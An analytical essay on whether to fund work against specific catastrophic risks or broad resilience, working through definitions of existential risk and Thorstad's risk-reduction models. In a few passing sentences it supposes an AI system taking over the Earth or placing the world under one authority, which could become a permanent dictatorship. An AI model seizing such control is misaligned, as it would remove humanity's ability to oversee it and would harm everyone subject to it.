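# Whether to concentrate effort on specific catastrophic risks

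## Specific risks, general work and what is being allocated

A donor with $10 million who wants to lower the chance of a worldwide catastrophe could fund pathogen screening, which routinely tests sewage or travellers to detect unfamiliar germs early. She could instead fund AI safety research, which looks for ways to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Or she could fund food stores, which would feed people after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact had dimmed the sun and ruined several harvests. Screening and safety research each deal with one threat, while food stores help after any of several, so the donor need not know in advance which will happen.

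Two arguments dominate the debate over this choice. Critics of focusing on a single threat argue that humanity has to survive all of them, so removing one does little good if another strikes anyway. Supporters reply that a limited budget achieves the most when it is spent on particular threats. Both arguments depend on terms that writers use in different ways, including "existential risk".

### Kinds of risk

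In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case, but Ord also includes a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers and a dystopia it can never escape. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, but a pandemic that killed a third of humanity would not be if the survivors rebuilt over the next few centuries. Ord excludes even new dark ages, terrible as they would be, if they eventually end.

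That pandemic does count as a global catastrophe. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity would recover, so the category includes existential risks and many others.

The US Congress defined these risks a little differently in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Its definitions, now in Title 6 (*Domestic Security*) of the U.S. Code, treat a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events grave enough "to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and limit existential risk to human extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Greaves (2023) argues that a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. For example, a war could permanently leave a small population at subsistence level, or a totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently.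 Extreme climate change could reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. The definition is also too broad, since humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, and only premature extinction is a catastrophe in a sense relevant to decisions. Greaves leans towards defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future (the value of each possible future, weighted by its probability). How large a fraction is vague, and she thinks 90% or 50% would both be reasonable.

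How much food stores matter to a donor depends on the definition chosen. If only extinction counts, they matter only to the extent that hunger might otherwise kill the last survivors. If permanent collapse also counts, they matter too for preserving enough people and enough of a working society to rebuild. A donor who cares about global catastrophes as such will count every life the food saves.

Risk factors are conditions that raise existential risk without being the final cause of a catastrophe. Great-power war is the usual example. Even if many people survived it, it might push governments to build biological weapons or deploy AI systems that nobody has checked properly. Smoking is similar in public health. Doctors record the resulting deaths as cancer or heart disease, but reducing smoking prevents some of them.

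Finally, resilience is the ability to survive and recover from a catastrophe that nobody prevented. The food stores are an example. US law on catastrophe planning includes a modest version of this idea. The text on GovInfo calls for steps to strengthen "individual resiliency", including better domestic supplies of critical goods and basic necessities.

### Broad and targeted work

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Beckstead (2013) placed attempts to influence the far future on a spectrum from broad to targeted. Broad approaches rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee. For instance, curing a child's blindness may make her a more productive adult and give her parents more free time, and all of them go on to affect other people, who affect others in turn. Targeted approaches aim at a specific effect on the far future, or at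 a fairly narrow class of ripple effects. Better education for talented young people is near the broad end of the spectrum, stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth is near the targeted end, and teaching children to be good stewards of the future is somewhere between.

Later that year, Beckstead's talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* drew a slightly different distinction. Its abstract contrasts work on specific pivotal challenges with work that improves humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of them. The food stores sit towards the targeted end by the thesis's wording, because the way food helps hungry people is foreseeable, but they are plainly broad by the talk's. The talk's version is more useful for catastrophic risks. In this usage, targeted work aims to lower one named risk, while broad work aims to help against many, including risks that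 nobody has yet named.

Beckstead's thesis covers not only catastrophes but any lasting change in the course of civilisation, such as slightly better moral values that persist for a very long time. He thought it reasonable to ask in detail which specific existential risks are largest and how best to reduce them. He was much less hopeful about identifying particular smaller changes in advance, because there are so many possibilities and their importance is so hard to predict. For these he suggested indirect methods, such as improving education, science or the political system. Part of the appeal of broad work in the thesis therefore depends on a goal that a donor concerned only with catastrophes may not share.

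### Paths and steps

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is a ‘broad intervention’ and what is a ‘narrow intervention’?*, Robert Wiblin (2015) complained that "broad" and "narrow" had come to cover several different distinctions, and listed six. The two that matter most here are the length of the causal chain from the work to the benefit and the number of separate chains. The other four are how many possible futures the work would succeed in, how many of its steps are weak, whether a weak step comes early or late, and whether the routes to the benefit fan out or close up along the way.

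In a comment below the post, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave the two main distinctions separate names. Work is direct if it needs few causal steps and indirect if it needs many. It is narrow if few causal paths lead from it to the benefit and broad if many do.

The number of steps in a plan should be considered separately from the number of paths to its benefit, because extra steps lower the chance of success while extra paths raise it. Suppose a plan needs ten things to go right in sequence, each with a 90% chance once the earlier ones have gone right. The plan then works about 35% of the time. If the same work opens three such paths, independent of one another and each sufficient on its own, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 72%. This is why Cotton-Barratt is particularly suspicious of work that is both indirect and narrow, where one mistake at any point in the reasoning can eliminate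 the entire benefit.

The 72% depends heavily on the chains being independent, though. Three chains that all need the same act of parliament will fail together if it doesn't pass. Wiblin noticed that most real plans combine a bottleneck with multiple paths, as when lobbying for a change in education policy depends on changing the law but can succeed in many ways after that.

The number of steps is also somewhat arbitrary. Wiblin's rule of thumb was to count only steps less than 99% likely to happen, and he admitted that the count still depends a good deal on how one groups them. A single step with an 81% chance is equivalent to two steps with a 90% chance each. The number of steps is therefore only a rough proxy for the chance that all of them happen.

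Having many paths to impact doesn't guarantee a good result either. If a project improves humanity's forecasting ability in a dozen ways but better forecasting turns out to be harmful, all twelve lead to harm. Wiblin thought that people who called their work broad or robust usually ignored this uncertainty about the final outcome. A large enough benefit can also make up for a narrow plan's fragility. In a later talk, Wiblin (2016) counted both targeted efforts against existential risk and the broader promotion of peace and wisdom among the most promising kinds of work.

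Cotton-Barratt would also hold direct, narrow work to a higher standard of proof than broad work, because it is usually easier to find out whether narrow work is effective. Getting the same proof for broad work could take more resources than the answer is worth.

Writers have classified bed nets as both broad and narrow work. Wiblin's examples of what people call "broader" include the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for nets, and his "narrower" examples include trying to stop a war between India and Pakistan. *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, uses nets as its model of narrow work, since someone distributes the net, someone hangs it, and it keeps mosquitoes off. Its model of broad work is promoting peace, which could lower existential risk in countless ways, each through a long series of events.

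The disagreement mostly disappears once one states the goal. The forum entry takes the goal to be saving lives from malaria, which nets achieve by one short path. Wiblin gave the nets the goal of "general human empowerment", which they can advance by many paths, through schooling, earnings, and the time that parents no longer spend nursing sick children. Similarly, a diplomat trying to stop one particular war has few paths to success, while a movement for peace in general has a great many. Calling a piece of work "broad" or "direct" therefore means little unless one also names its goal.

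Food stores raise a different difficulty. They help survivors in few steps and in essentially one way, by feeding them, but they can do so after several kinds of disaster. The number of causal paths through which a plan helps is therefore different from the number of threats it helps against. Wiblin's question about how many possible futures a plan would work in is closer to the number of threats.

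A vaccine platform is an even harder case. It is a standard way of making vaccines that keeps the same carrier and manufacturing process while developers swap in a piece of the new pathogen or the genetic code for it. The work is fairly indirect, because once the platform exists, people must still detect the outbreak, choose the right target, run trials, produce the doses and persuade the public to take them. A single investment can help against many pathogens. But all the vaccines depend on the same factories and on arriving in time, so a pathogen that spreads faster than the trials can run would defeat the platform, however many others it could handle.

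Whether the platform counts as targeted then depends on the list of risks. It is targeted if the list has a single entry for pandemics, and broad if influenza, coronaviruses and engineered smallpox each have their own. Either list will do, but a donor who changes lists halfway through will bias the comparison toward one project. It makes sense for her to list risks at the level at which she is choosing, which here is between pandemics, AI and nuclear war. On that list the platform is targeted work that applies to many pathogens.

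### Three questions about allocation

"How much should go to each risk?" can mean what share of the whole world's spending on avoiding catastrophe should go to pandemics, for example, and what share to asteroids. Beckstead's thesis is about priorities at this level, which he calls the global perspective. He warns that what is best for a particular individual could vary a good deal more.

The donor with $10 million, by contrast, takes existing spending as given and asks what her money would add. This is the marginal return, the reduction in risk from the next unit of effort. In *The Case for Longtermism*, a talk about the importance of effects on the distant future, Greaves describes an imaginary philanthropist, Shivani, in the same position. Shivani has no favourite cause and looks for the most cost-effective use of her money in the world as it stands today.

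Then there is the person deciding what to work on, whose training, talents and job offers all bear on the answer.

These answers can differ. Pandemics might deserve the largest share of world spending while the next $10 million does more good on some threat that governments have ignored. A virologist might do best to work on pandemics even if AI deserved both the largest share of world spending and the next $10 million. Anyone who proposes a rule for dividing a budget has to specify which question it answers, and many disagreements about priorities come from people answering different questions.

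### What the probabilities mean

Answering all three questions requires probabilities, but nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe. An insurer can use past house fires to set prices, but there are no past human extinctions to count, and anyone alive to look for one will find none. So what does it mean to put the risk at 10% over the next century?

She may be reporting her own degree of confidence, which philosophers call a credence. A credence of 10% means she expects the catastrophe about as strongly as she would expect to draw the only red ball from a bag of ten. Credences can change for silly reasons, as with Greaves's example of someone who becomes far gloomier about humanity's prospects after a bad day or a tingle in the little finger.

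She may instead mean an evidential probability, which is how strongly the available evidence supports the claim, regardless of how anyone feels about it. It can differ between two careful people who know different things.

Or she may mean an objective chance, a fact about the state of the world. In this sense, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if the laws of physics already determine how it will land. Greaves suggests that theories of human and political behaviour might include such chances too. Her example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

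An outcome's probability given the available evidence can differ greatly from its objective chance. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, although only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else has good grounds for hope, so a recovery is likely on their evidence, but its objective chance is close to zero.

A donor cannot look up the objective chance of a catastrophe, so she has to rely on the evidence she has. The probability based on that evidence can fall even when her money has not reduced the risk. Suppose astronomers finish a survey of the sky and find no large asteroid on a collision course. The evidential probability of an impact falls, but the survey has not changed any asteroid's path. It may still be well worth funding, since people learn from it whether they need a deflection mission, but the fall in probability is not a risk reduction that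 the funding caused. To measure what a project would achieve, she needs to compare the chance of catastrophe if she funds it with the chance if she does not, judging both on the same evidence. Greaves similarly prefers to define catastrophe by what an event would bring about rather than by what it would be a sign of.

Evidence about events that have never happened comes partly from near misses. Ord describes one aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 during the Cuban crisis. Its captain, under depth charges and out of radio contact, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On the other three submarines in the group, that would have been enough to launch. But B-59 also happened to carry the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. The episode is surely some evidence of how likely nuclear war was that year. Getting from there to a probability of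 existential catastrophe requires judging whether the captain would really have fired (Ord allows that he might not have), whether the exchange would have escalated, and whether civilisation would have failed to recover. Kennedy's odds cover only the war. If the chance of war was one in three, and a war had, say, a 5% chance of ending in permanent collapse, the existential risk from the crisis was about 1.7%, but no record of past events provides the 5% figure.

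The published figures therefore rest on expert judgement. Beckstead reported that some people who had studied the matter carefully put the odds of civilisation's destruction within a century above 10%. He added that such assessments involve subjectivity and selection bias (people who think extinction likely are presumably more inclined to study it). The U.S. Code also requires expert estimates in the report on global catastrophic and existential risk that the Secretary of Homeland Security must produce every ten years.

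A figure of this kind is also meaningless without a time period. *What is existential security?* points out that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe practically certain eventually if it never falls. The survival probability is the chance of getting through a given period without an existential catastrophe from any source. With a constant risk of 0.1% a year, it is about 90% for a century and about 37% for a thousand years.

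## Does solving one risk matter if others remain?

In *Introducing the Existential Risks Introductory Course (ERIC)*, Nandini Shiralkar and Callum McDougall (2022) published the syllabus of an eight-week course that their organisation, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, had run earlier that year. Four of the eight weeks deal with specific risks, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. A reader commenting on the EA Forum post asked why anyone would begin with specific risks, and what use it is to solve one problem if another then destroys us.

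A commenter on a Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative post replied "so what?" to the idea of perfectly solving the risks from AI and genetic engineering, because the process that produced them would keep producing new dangers. The commenter was probably Phil Tanny, since *All of Phil Tanny's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his comments on the forum LessWrong, makes the same case in almost the same words. Tanny thought that knowledge was growing ever faster and giving people ever larger powers, while human maturity grew slowly if at all. He compared working on AI or genetic engineering to mopping up puddles every time it rained instead of mending the roof.

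McDougall agreed with a good deal of this and defended work on individual risks as the more productive option, but he did not take up the logic of the objection itself. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Humanity has to survive every existential threat, because a single failure is final.
2. Growing knowledge produces new threats faster than people can deal with them.
3. So a threat that nobody has dealt with will sooner or later destroy civilisation.
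4. Solving one threat is worth something only if humanity goes on to survive all the others.
5. So solving any one threat makes no difference.

The commenter never states the fourth step, but his conclusion does not follow without it. When pressed, he softened that conclusion, saying he objected only to an almost exclusive focus on particular risks. The stronger version is still worth testing because, if it were right, the donor could choose between targeted and broad work without looking at any projects.

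### Surviving two risks

The commenter wrote that with existential risks "we have to win every time, and can't afford to lose once". That is true by definition for existential catastrophes but false for other global catastrophes. Tanny's favourite example was nuclear war, and a LessWrong user called gilch replied that even a catastrophic nuclear war would leave a lot of survivors. If the donor's pathogen screening prevents a pandemic that would have killed 100 million people, it has saved those people even if AI later kills their grandchildren. So the objection has no force for someone who cares about preventing global catastrophes in their own right.

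For existential risks, the arithmetic is short. Suppose that each risk is independent of the others, meaning that the chance of one does not depend on what happens with the rest. (Wars that set off pandemics break this assumption.) The survival probability is then the product of the chances of surviving each risk:

survival = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃) × …

With two risks, A and B, removing one or both has these effects:

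| Risks over the period | Survival now | Without A | Without B | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 10%, B 10% | 81% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| A 10%, B 90% | 9% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| A 10%, B 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% |

The bottom row is the only one where removing A achieves nothing. In the top row, removing A adds 9 percentage points, nearly the full 10, even though B remains.

The objection is partly right, as the middle row shows. Removing A alone adds 1 point and removing B alone adds 81, but removing both adds 91, which is 9 more than the sum. The two solutions are complements, meaning each is worth more if the other is in place. In 9% of possible futures, neither threat would be fatal even if nothing else killed humanity first. Only A would be fatal in 1%, only B in 81%, and both in the remaining 9%. Removing one threat saves humanity only in the futures where that threat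 alone would be fatal. The extra 9 points come from the futures where both would be fatal, because saving humanity there requires both solutions.

The fourth step in effect treats every future as one where both would strike. But a donor who funds work on A only needs to believe that there is some chance of surviving B, even if no one ever solves it. The value of her work is proportional to the chance of surviving the other risks. If those risks together come to 20%, each percentage point she takes off A adds 0.8 points to the chance of survival.

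Even on very pessimistic estimates of the other risks, removing A would keep much of its value. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023), a philosophy paper, cites some of the most pessimistic published figures. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for human extinction by the same date, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave 50% for a collapse of civilisation. If the other risks came to 50%, they would halve the value of removing A, which gives her a reason to look hard at the larger risk before settling on the smaller one.

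### Threats that keep arriving

All this covers a fixed list of threats over a fixed period, but the commenter's main point was that the list keeps growing. Tanny argued that each discovery makes further discoveries easier, that the process has no known end, and that it would be odd if people had already invented every technology capable of wrecking civilisation. It is safe to assume that another will be invented, though nobody can say what it will be.

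That much seems plausible, but the claim that threats arrive faster than people can deal with them is harder to support. The Forum commenter's main evidence is that after some seventy years there is still no way out of the nuclear threat. This is a fair point, but it concerns only one threat. Jason Crawford, replying to Tanny on LessWrong, pointed out that growth doesn't depend on knowledge alone, because a world that kept its knowledge but lost its wealth, infrastructure and institutions would slow down greatly. People have also made progress on some threats. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* reports that since the 1990s the Space Guard Survey, a set of projects funded by the US Congress, has mapped about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, for $70 million. People needed a great deal of knowledge to locate these asteroids, a danger that knowledge had not created.

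An endless supply of threats does not make catastrophe certain either. Suppose that a new threat appears every century, with a 20% chance of ending everything in the first century, 10% in the second, 5% in the third, and so on, halving forever. Multiplying the survival chances (80% × 90% × 95% × 97.5% × …) gives about 65%, so humanity would probably survive all of these infinitely many threats. Eventual catastrophe is certain when the total risk per century does not fall, or falls too slowly. So the second step has to be a claim about the size of the risk, which counting threats does not establish.

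If the commenter is right and the risk never falls, we can use Thorstad's model to work out whether solving one threat still achieves anything. Ord and Thomas Adamczewski built the original version. Thorstad extended it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and later published the finished argument in *High risk, low reward*. The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk, r, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value happens afterwards.

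The expected value of the future is then the value of each century multiplied by the chance of getting through it:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

If r is 20% and someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f of 10%, leaving every later century as dangerous as before, the risk this century falls from 20% to 18%. Humanity's chance of surviving the century therefore rises by 2 percentage points. Survival is worth 5v, which is v for this century plus 4v for the future that follows, so the reduction in risk is worth 2% of 5v, or 0.1v.

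If r is 2% instead, the same proportional cut improves the odds by only 0.2 points, but getting through is now worth 50v. The answer is 0.1v again. In general the cut adds f × r to the chance of survival, survival is worth v/r, and the two r's cancel:

value of the cut = f × v

The value of reducing risk therefore doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but less of a future to save, and these two effects cancel out.

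Thorstad repeats the calculation for cuts of equal absolute size, because some readers will feel that halving a 20% risk must be harder than halving a 2% risk. The result is worse for the pessimist, since cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 0.2%.

### Worth doing, or astronomically valuable?

These results refute the claim that solving one threat makes no difference. In the model, catastrophe is eventually certain, as the objection assumes, but reducing the risk is still worth f × v. Similarly, doctors treat pneumonia in patients who will eventually die of something else.

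Whether f × v is large depends on f. Suppose the donor's $10 million cut this century's existential risk by one part in a million. A century of life for 8 billion people is 800 billion years, so she would save the equivalent of 800,000 years, at about $12.50 each. That would be an excellent use of money by any ordinary standard. If her $10 million cut the risk by only one part in a billion, each year would cost $12,500, and she could probably do better by buying bed nets. Nobody knows which figure is closer for any actual project, but the answer depends on what the work can achieve, not on the other threats.

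The model does count against a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls the astronomical value thesis, that the best ways of reducing existential risk today are astronomically valuable. Its defenders point to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and conclude that reducing the risk matters far more than fighting poverty or disease. In the simple model, even eliminating this century's risk can be worth no more than v. A cut of one part in a trillion is worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may be worth more than that. Still, "we cannot entirely diminish the importance of taking existential threats seriously," he said in Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023).

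The assumption that every century is worth the same is open to doubt, because later centuries might have more people living better lives. If the value of a century grows linearly, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times this one, a 10% cut at 20% risk is worth 0.5v instead of 0.1v. If value grows with the square of time, the cut is worth 4.5v, and if it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in every direction, 60.5v. The last figure is no longer small, but Thorstad warns against relying on it, since demographers expect the population to shrink and the expansion would have to start soon and continue without pause. Growth also strengthens his main point, because if value grows with the square of time, the same proportional cut is worth about 10,000 times as much at 0.2% risk as at 20%.

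A more important limit, for someone asking about *solving* a threat, is that the cut lasts only one century. People who talk of solving a problem usually mean for good. So suppose that work today reduces the risk by the fraction f in every century. Thorstad's formula for the gain is then

f/(1 − f) × v/r

With r at 20%, a permanent 10% cut in risk is worth five-ninths of v, more than five times as much as a temporary one. Permanently removing a threat that makes up half of the total lowers the risk from 20% to 10% per century. This raises the expected value of the future from 4v to 9v, more than doubling it even though all the other threats remain. However, even a permanent 90% cut is worth only 45v, and it is hard to believe that an institution founded today could keep risks down for thousands of years. Work on the source of all the risks faces the same difficulty.

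### The time of perils

The calculation changes if the danger is temporary. Many people who think existential risk is high today also expect it to fall. On this view, humanity is passing through a "time of perils", an idea that *High risk, low reward* traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. New technologies have given people the means to destroy themselves, but if people learn to control those technologies, they will reach a much safer period.

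If the risk this century is 20%, as in the first example, but then drops to 0.1% per century and stays there, a 10% cut in this century's risk still improves the odds of surviving the century by 2 percentage points. But surviving is now worth 1,000v (v for this century plus 999v for the safer future), so the cut is worth 20v, two hundred times the earlier result.

The date of the drop matters as much as its size. For a perilous period of N centuries followed by a safe future worth S, Thorstad's formula for the value of the cut is

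f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

The first part is never more than v. Almost everything depends on the second part, and it shrinks by a fifth for every extra century at 20% risk, because humanity has to get through all of them before it can enjoy the safe future. For a 10% cut in this century's risk, the formula gives:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
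|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% daily chance of dying. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long and happy life, so she should spend almost anything to survive those two days. The other faces it for a year. He will almost certainly die before it ends whatever he does, so he would be wiser to enjoy the time he has.

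So the astronomical value thesis requires the danger to end soon and the later risk to be very low. Why would anyone expect that?

Sagan hoped, as Ord does, that humanity would grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail and tries to estimate how much unity could achieve. A government responsible for 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many to protect if it governed everyone, so he reckons unity would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times more important to it. If the risk fell in the same proportion, from 20% to 1%, the top row of the table gives at most 2v. This bound could be too low, because unity would also end races between rivals, which may be a large part of the danger. But he is surely right that nobody has explained how the risk would fall two-hundredfold.

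Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument, which Thorstad counts among the best. As people grow richer, another bit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, society divides its workers between producing consumption goods and producing safety, and the risk at any time is

risk = δ × Cᵉ × H⁻ᵝ

where C is the output of consumption goods, H is the output of safety, and the other letters are positive constants. Consumption pushes the risk up and safety pushes it down. Under a range of conditions a rich society does best to move so many workers into safety that the risk falls towards zero, perhaps after rising for several centuries. If this is right, it is also the best available answer to the Forum commenter, since it gives a reason why care might catch up with power.

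Thorstad's main objection is that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of risk. Consumption does cause climate change, but the threats that worry pessimists most, such as engineered pathogens and misaligned AI, come from technology, which improves both the safety sector and the dangerous one. Safety research can be dangerous too. Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids because people could use the same methods to steer one towards the Earth. Aschenbrenner's result also assumes that a society allocates its resources optimally. Actual governments have a strong incentive to leave the expense of safety to each other, which is much of why people worry about existential risk.

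Others hope to reduce the risk by settling several planets, so that no asteroid or volcano could kill everyone. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6, so removing all the natural risk would hardly change the total. A pathogen designed to kill everyone could travel on the settlers' ships, and an AI system that had taken over the Earth could presumably reach Mars without much difficulty. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but they are many millennia away, and the table shows that a drop in risk that late is worth little.

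The remaining possibility is that an advanced AI system might manage every other danger on humanity's behalf, perhaps by placing the whole world under one authority. Thorstad mentions this idea in a footnote and sets it aside as too large a subject for the paper. This is an awkward gap, because many of the people he is arguing with rely on the idea. Mitchell Porter, for instance, told Tanny that AI was humanity's "successor" rather than one more technology on the list, and that solving it was pivotal to everything else. But an authority strong enough to end all other existential risks could also become the permanent dictatorship that Greaves counts as an existential catastrophe.

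### State risks and transition risks

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from transition risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. Humanity runs a risk of asteroid impact for as long as it lives on one planet without defences, and a risk of nuclear war for as long as hostile countries keep large arsenals. A transition risk comes from making a particular change, and it ends once the change is complete. Bostrom's main example is the creation of AI systems far more capable than people. Making this change faster doesn't automatically make it safer.

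Thorstad's simple model treats all existential risk as state risk, so humanity faces the same odds of catastrophe every century, even after surviving the previous one. The time of perils hypothesis fits the view that most of today's risk comes from one or two transitions, because work that gets humanity safely through a transition does not need repeating. In these terms, the Forum commenter expects an endless series of transitions, each at least as dangerous as the last.

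The distinction also shows how much the remaining risks matter. Suppose that 15 of this century's 20 percentage points of risk come from the transition to advanced AI and the other 5 from state risks that nobody ever reduces. If humanity survives this century, the later risk is 5% per century and the future after this century is worth 19v. A 10% cut in this century's total risk is then worth 0.4v, which is four times its value in the simple model but one-fiftieth of what it would be worth if the later risk were 0.1% per century. So anyone who believes that safe AI would be astronomically valuable must also believe that the other risks will become very small, whether because of AI or something else.

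### Replies to Thorstad

A later paper by Thorstad criticises the arithmetic of existential risk more widely. According to the post *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he argues that leading models leave out morally important parameters and so inflate the value of reducing risk by many orders of magnitude. One of the mistakes he describes concerns cumulative risk, the risk over humanity's entire future. A small cut in cumulative risk would be very valuable, but it would require lowering the risk in century after century, and the projects people can fund mostly lower it for a short time. Another mistake is to overlook background risk, the danger from everything a project leaves untouched. The Forum objection is right that background risk matters, but wrong to claim that nothing makes any difference.

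A blog post, *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, defends the argument that Thorstad attacks. On this argument, even a slight reduction in extinction risk is enormously valuable because the future could contain a vast number of people living excellent lives, 10⁵² by one estimate, and extinction would prevent them from existing. The argument works only if the risk falls over time. At a constant 20% per century, the chance of surviving another hundred centuries is about two in ten billion, and it would take far longer than that for 10⁵² people to live.

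However, even a small chance that the risk will fall later can greatly increase the value of reducing it now. If the donor gives a 10% credence to a drop to 0.1% after this century and 90% to no drop, a 10% cut in risk this century is worth 10% of 20v plus 90% of 0.1v, or about 2.1v. That is about twenty times what it would be worth if she had ruled out the drop. Even a credence of 0.5% would roughly double the value. Thorstad's objections to the time of perils would have to make her credence very low to remove its influence on the total, and showing that the arguments for it are inconclusive does not justify a credence that low.

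But the lower her credence, the more her decision depends on an outcome she thinks will almost certainly not happen. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad notes that some philosophers would give such small chances much less weight than their expected value implies. A donor who agrees with them can still fund work on a single threat, but she needs to justify it by the lives it is likely to save in the next century or so.

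## The case for working on particular threats

McDougall gave the Forum commenter three reasons for working on specific risks. He argued that good opportunities for broad work are scarce, while some specific risks, such as pandemics and AI, remain very neglected. He also argued that work on one risk teaches people what works against others, and that solving some risks might directly lower the rest. A donor who accepts the first reason can prefer targeted work without accepting the other two, so most of the case depends on it.

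### Are good broad projects scarce?

The first reason holds only if, among projects that still lack money, the best targeted one lowers existential risk by more per dollar than the best broad one. McDougall was thinking of one kind of broad work, the cultural and philosophical change that the commenter wanted, and he said a really promising way to bring it about would probably change his mind. But cultural change is perhaps the hardest kind of broad work to plan, so its difficulty is weak evidence that other broad work is hard.

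Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, consider a wider range of ways to reduce existential risk. Better education could produce voters who demand sensible policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and more scientists and officials to manage those risks. Better forecasting could reveal new dangers earlier. Preventing war between great powers would make nuclear war less likely. They think it is fairly clear that such work lowers existential risk, but not by how much. Because the work also benefits people alive today, governments and large foundations already spend heavily on much of it. Further progress may be so hard that a donor would do more good by buying bed nets.

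They make two exceptions: long-term forecasting, which gets little money, and health systems in poor countries, many of which are badly underfunded. More than half of the world's countries fall below the minimum standards of the International Health Regulations, an agreement on detecting and reporting outbreaks. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated the effect of bringing every country's human and animal health systems up to those standards. On most of the risk estimates they surveyed, the project would save more expected lives per dollar than bed nets do, even counting only the lives saved by preventing extinction. Greaves and Tarsney find this convincing. The project counts as targeted on the donor's list of risks because it deals with pandemics, but most of her money would go to ordinary clinics and laboratories.

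They are much less sure about attempts to permanently improve humanity's values or political institutions. Talented people have been trying for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions, and nothing guarantees that an improvement will last, whereas extinction is permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) is more hopeful about this general kind of work, arguing that many projects can substantially influence the long-term future without reducing existential risk, and that ignoring them would make sense if likely futures were either very good or very poor, with little in between. Like Beckstead's thesis, though, it has a wider goal than preventing catastrophes.

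According to the EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions, Ord pointed out in chapter 6 of *The Precipice* that broad work receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. People can therefore disagree a good deal about which is better in principle and still agree that the next dollar should go to targeted work.

The argument relies on diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of a budget does as much good as the one before, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there. If broad work gets 30,000 times as much money as targeted work, an extra dollar is equally useful in either only if doubling the broad budget would do 30,000 times as much good as doubling the targeted one. Few supporters of broad work would claim a difference that large.

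But the ratio depends on what one counts. Greaves and Tarsney, for illustration, put the world's spending on existential risk at about $1 billion a year. Ten thousand times that is $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output. Budgets for forecasting and peacemaking are far smaller, so the broad side has to include huge public services such as education, which costs the world roughly $5 trillion a year. Hardly anyone spends that money to prevent catastrophes. The targeted total also depends on what is included. If only $100 million of spending counts as targeted, education alone gives a ratio of 50,000. If $10 billion of public spending on outbreaks and arms control counts too, the ratio drops below 500.

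A more serious problem is that a donor funds a particular project rather than the average one. Adding $10 million to the world's spending on schools would increase it by two parts in a million, and Ord's ratio is a very good reason not to do that. The same $10 million might triple the budget of an institute that trains long-range forecasters, and government spending on schools has no bearing on whether that is a good idea. So I read Ord's ratio as an argument against adding to the largest broad budgets, but not against funding small, neglected broad projects.

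### Lessons and side benefits

McDougall's second reason was that people can learn which strategies work, such as regulation, slower research or public education, only by trying them on an actual risk. The commenter accepted this. But the lessons carry over to other risks only if the strategy worked because of something those risks share, and if somebody passes the lessons on in time.

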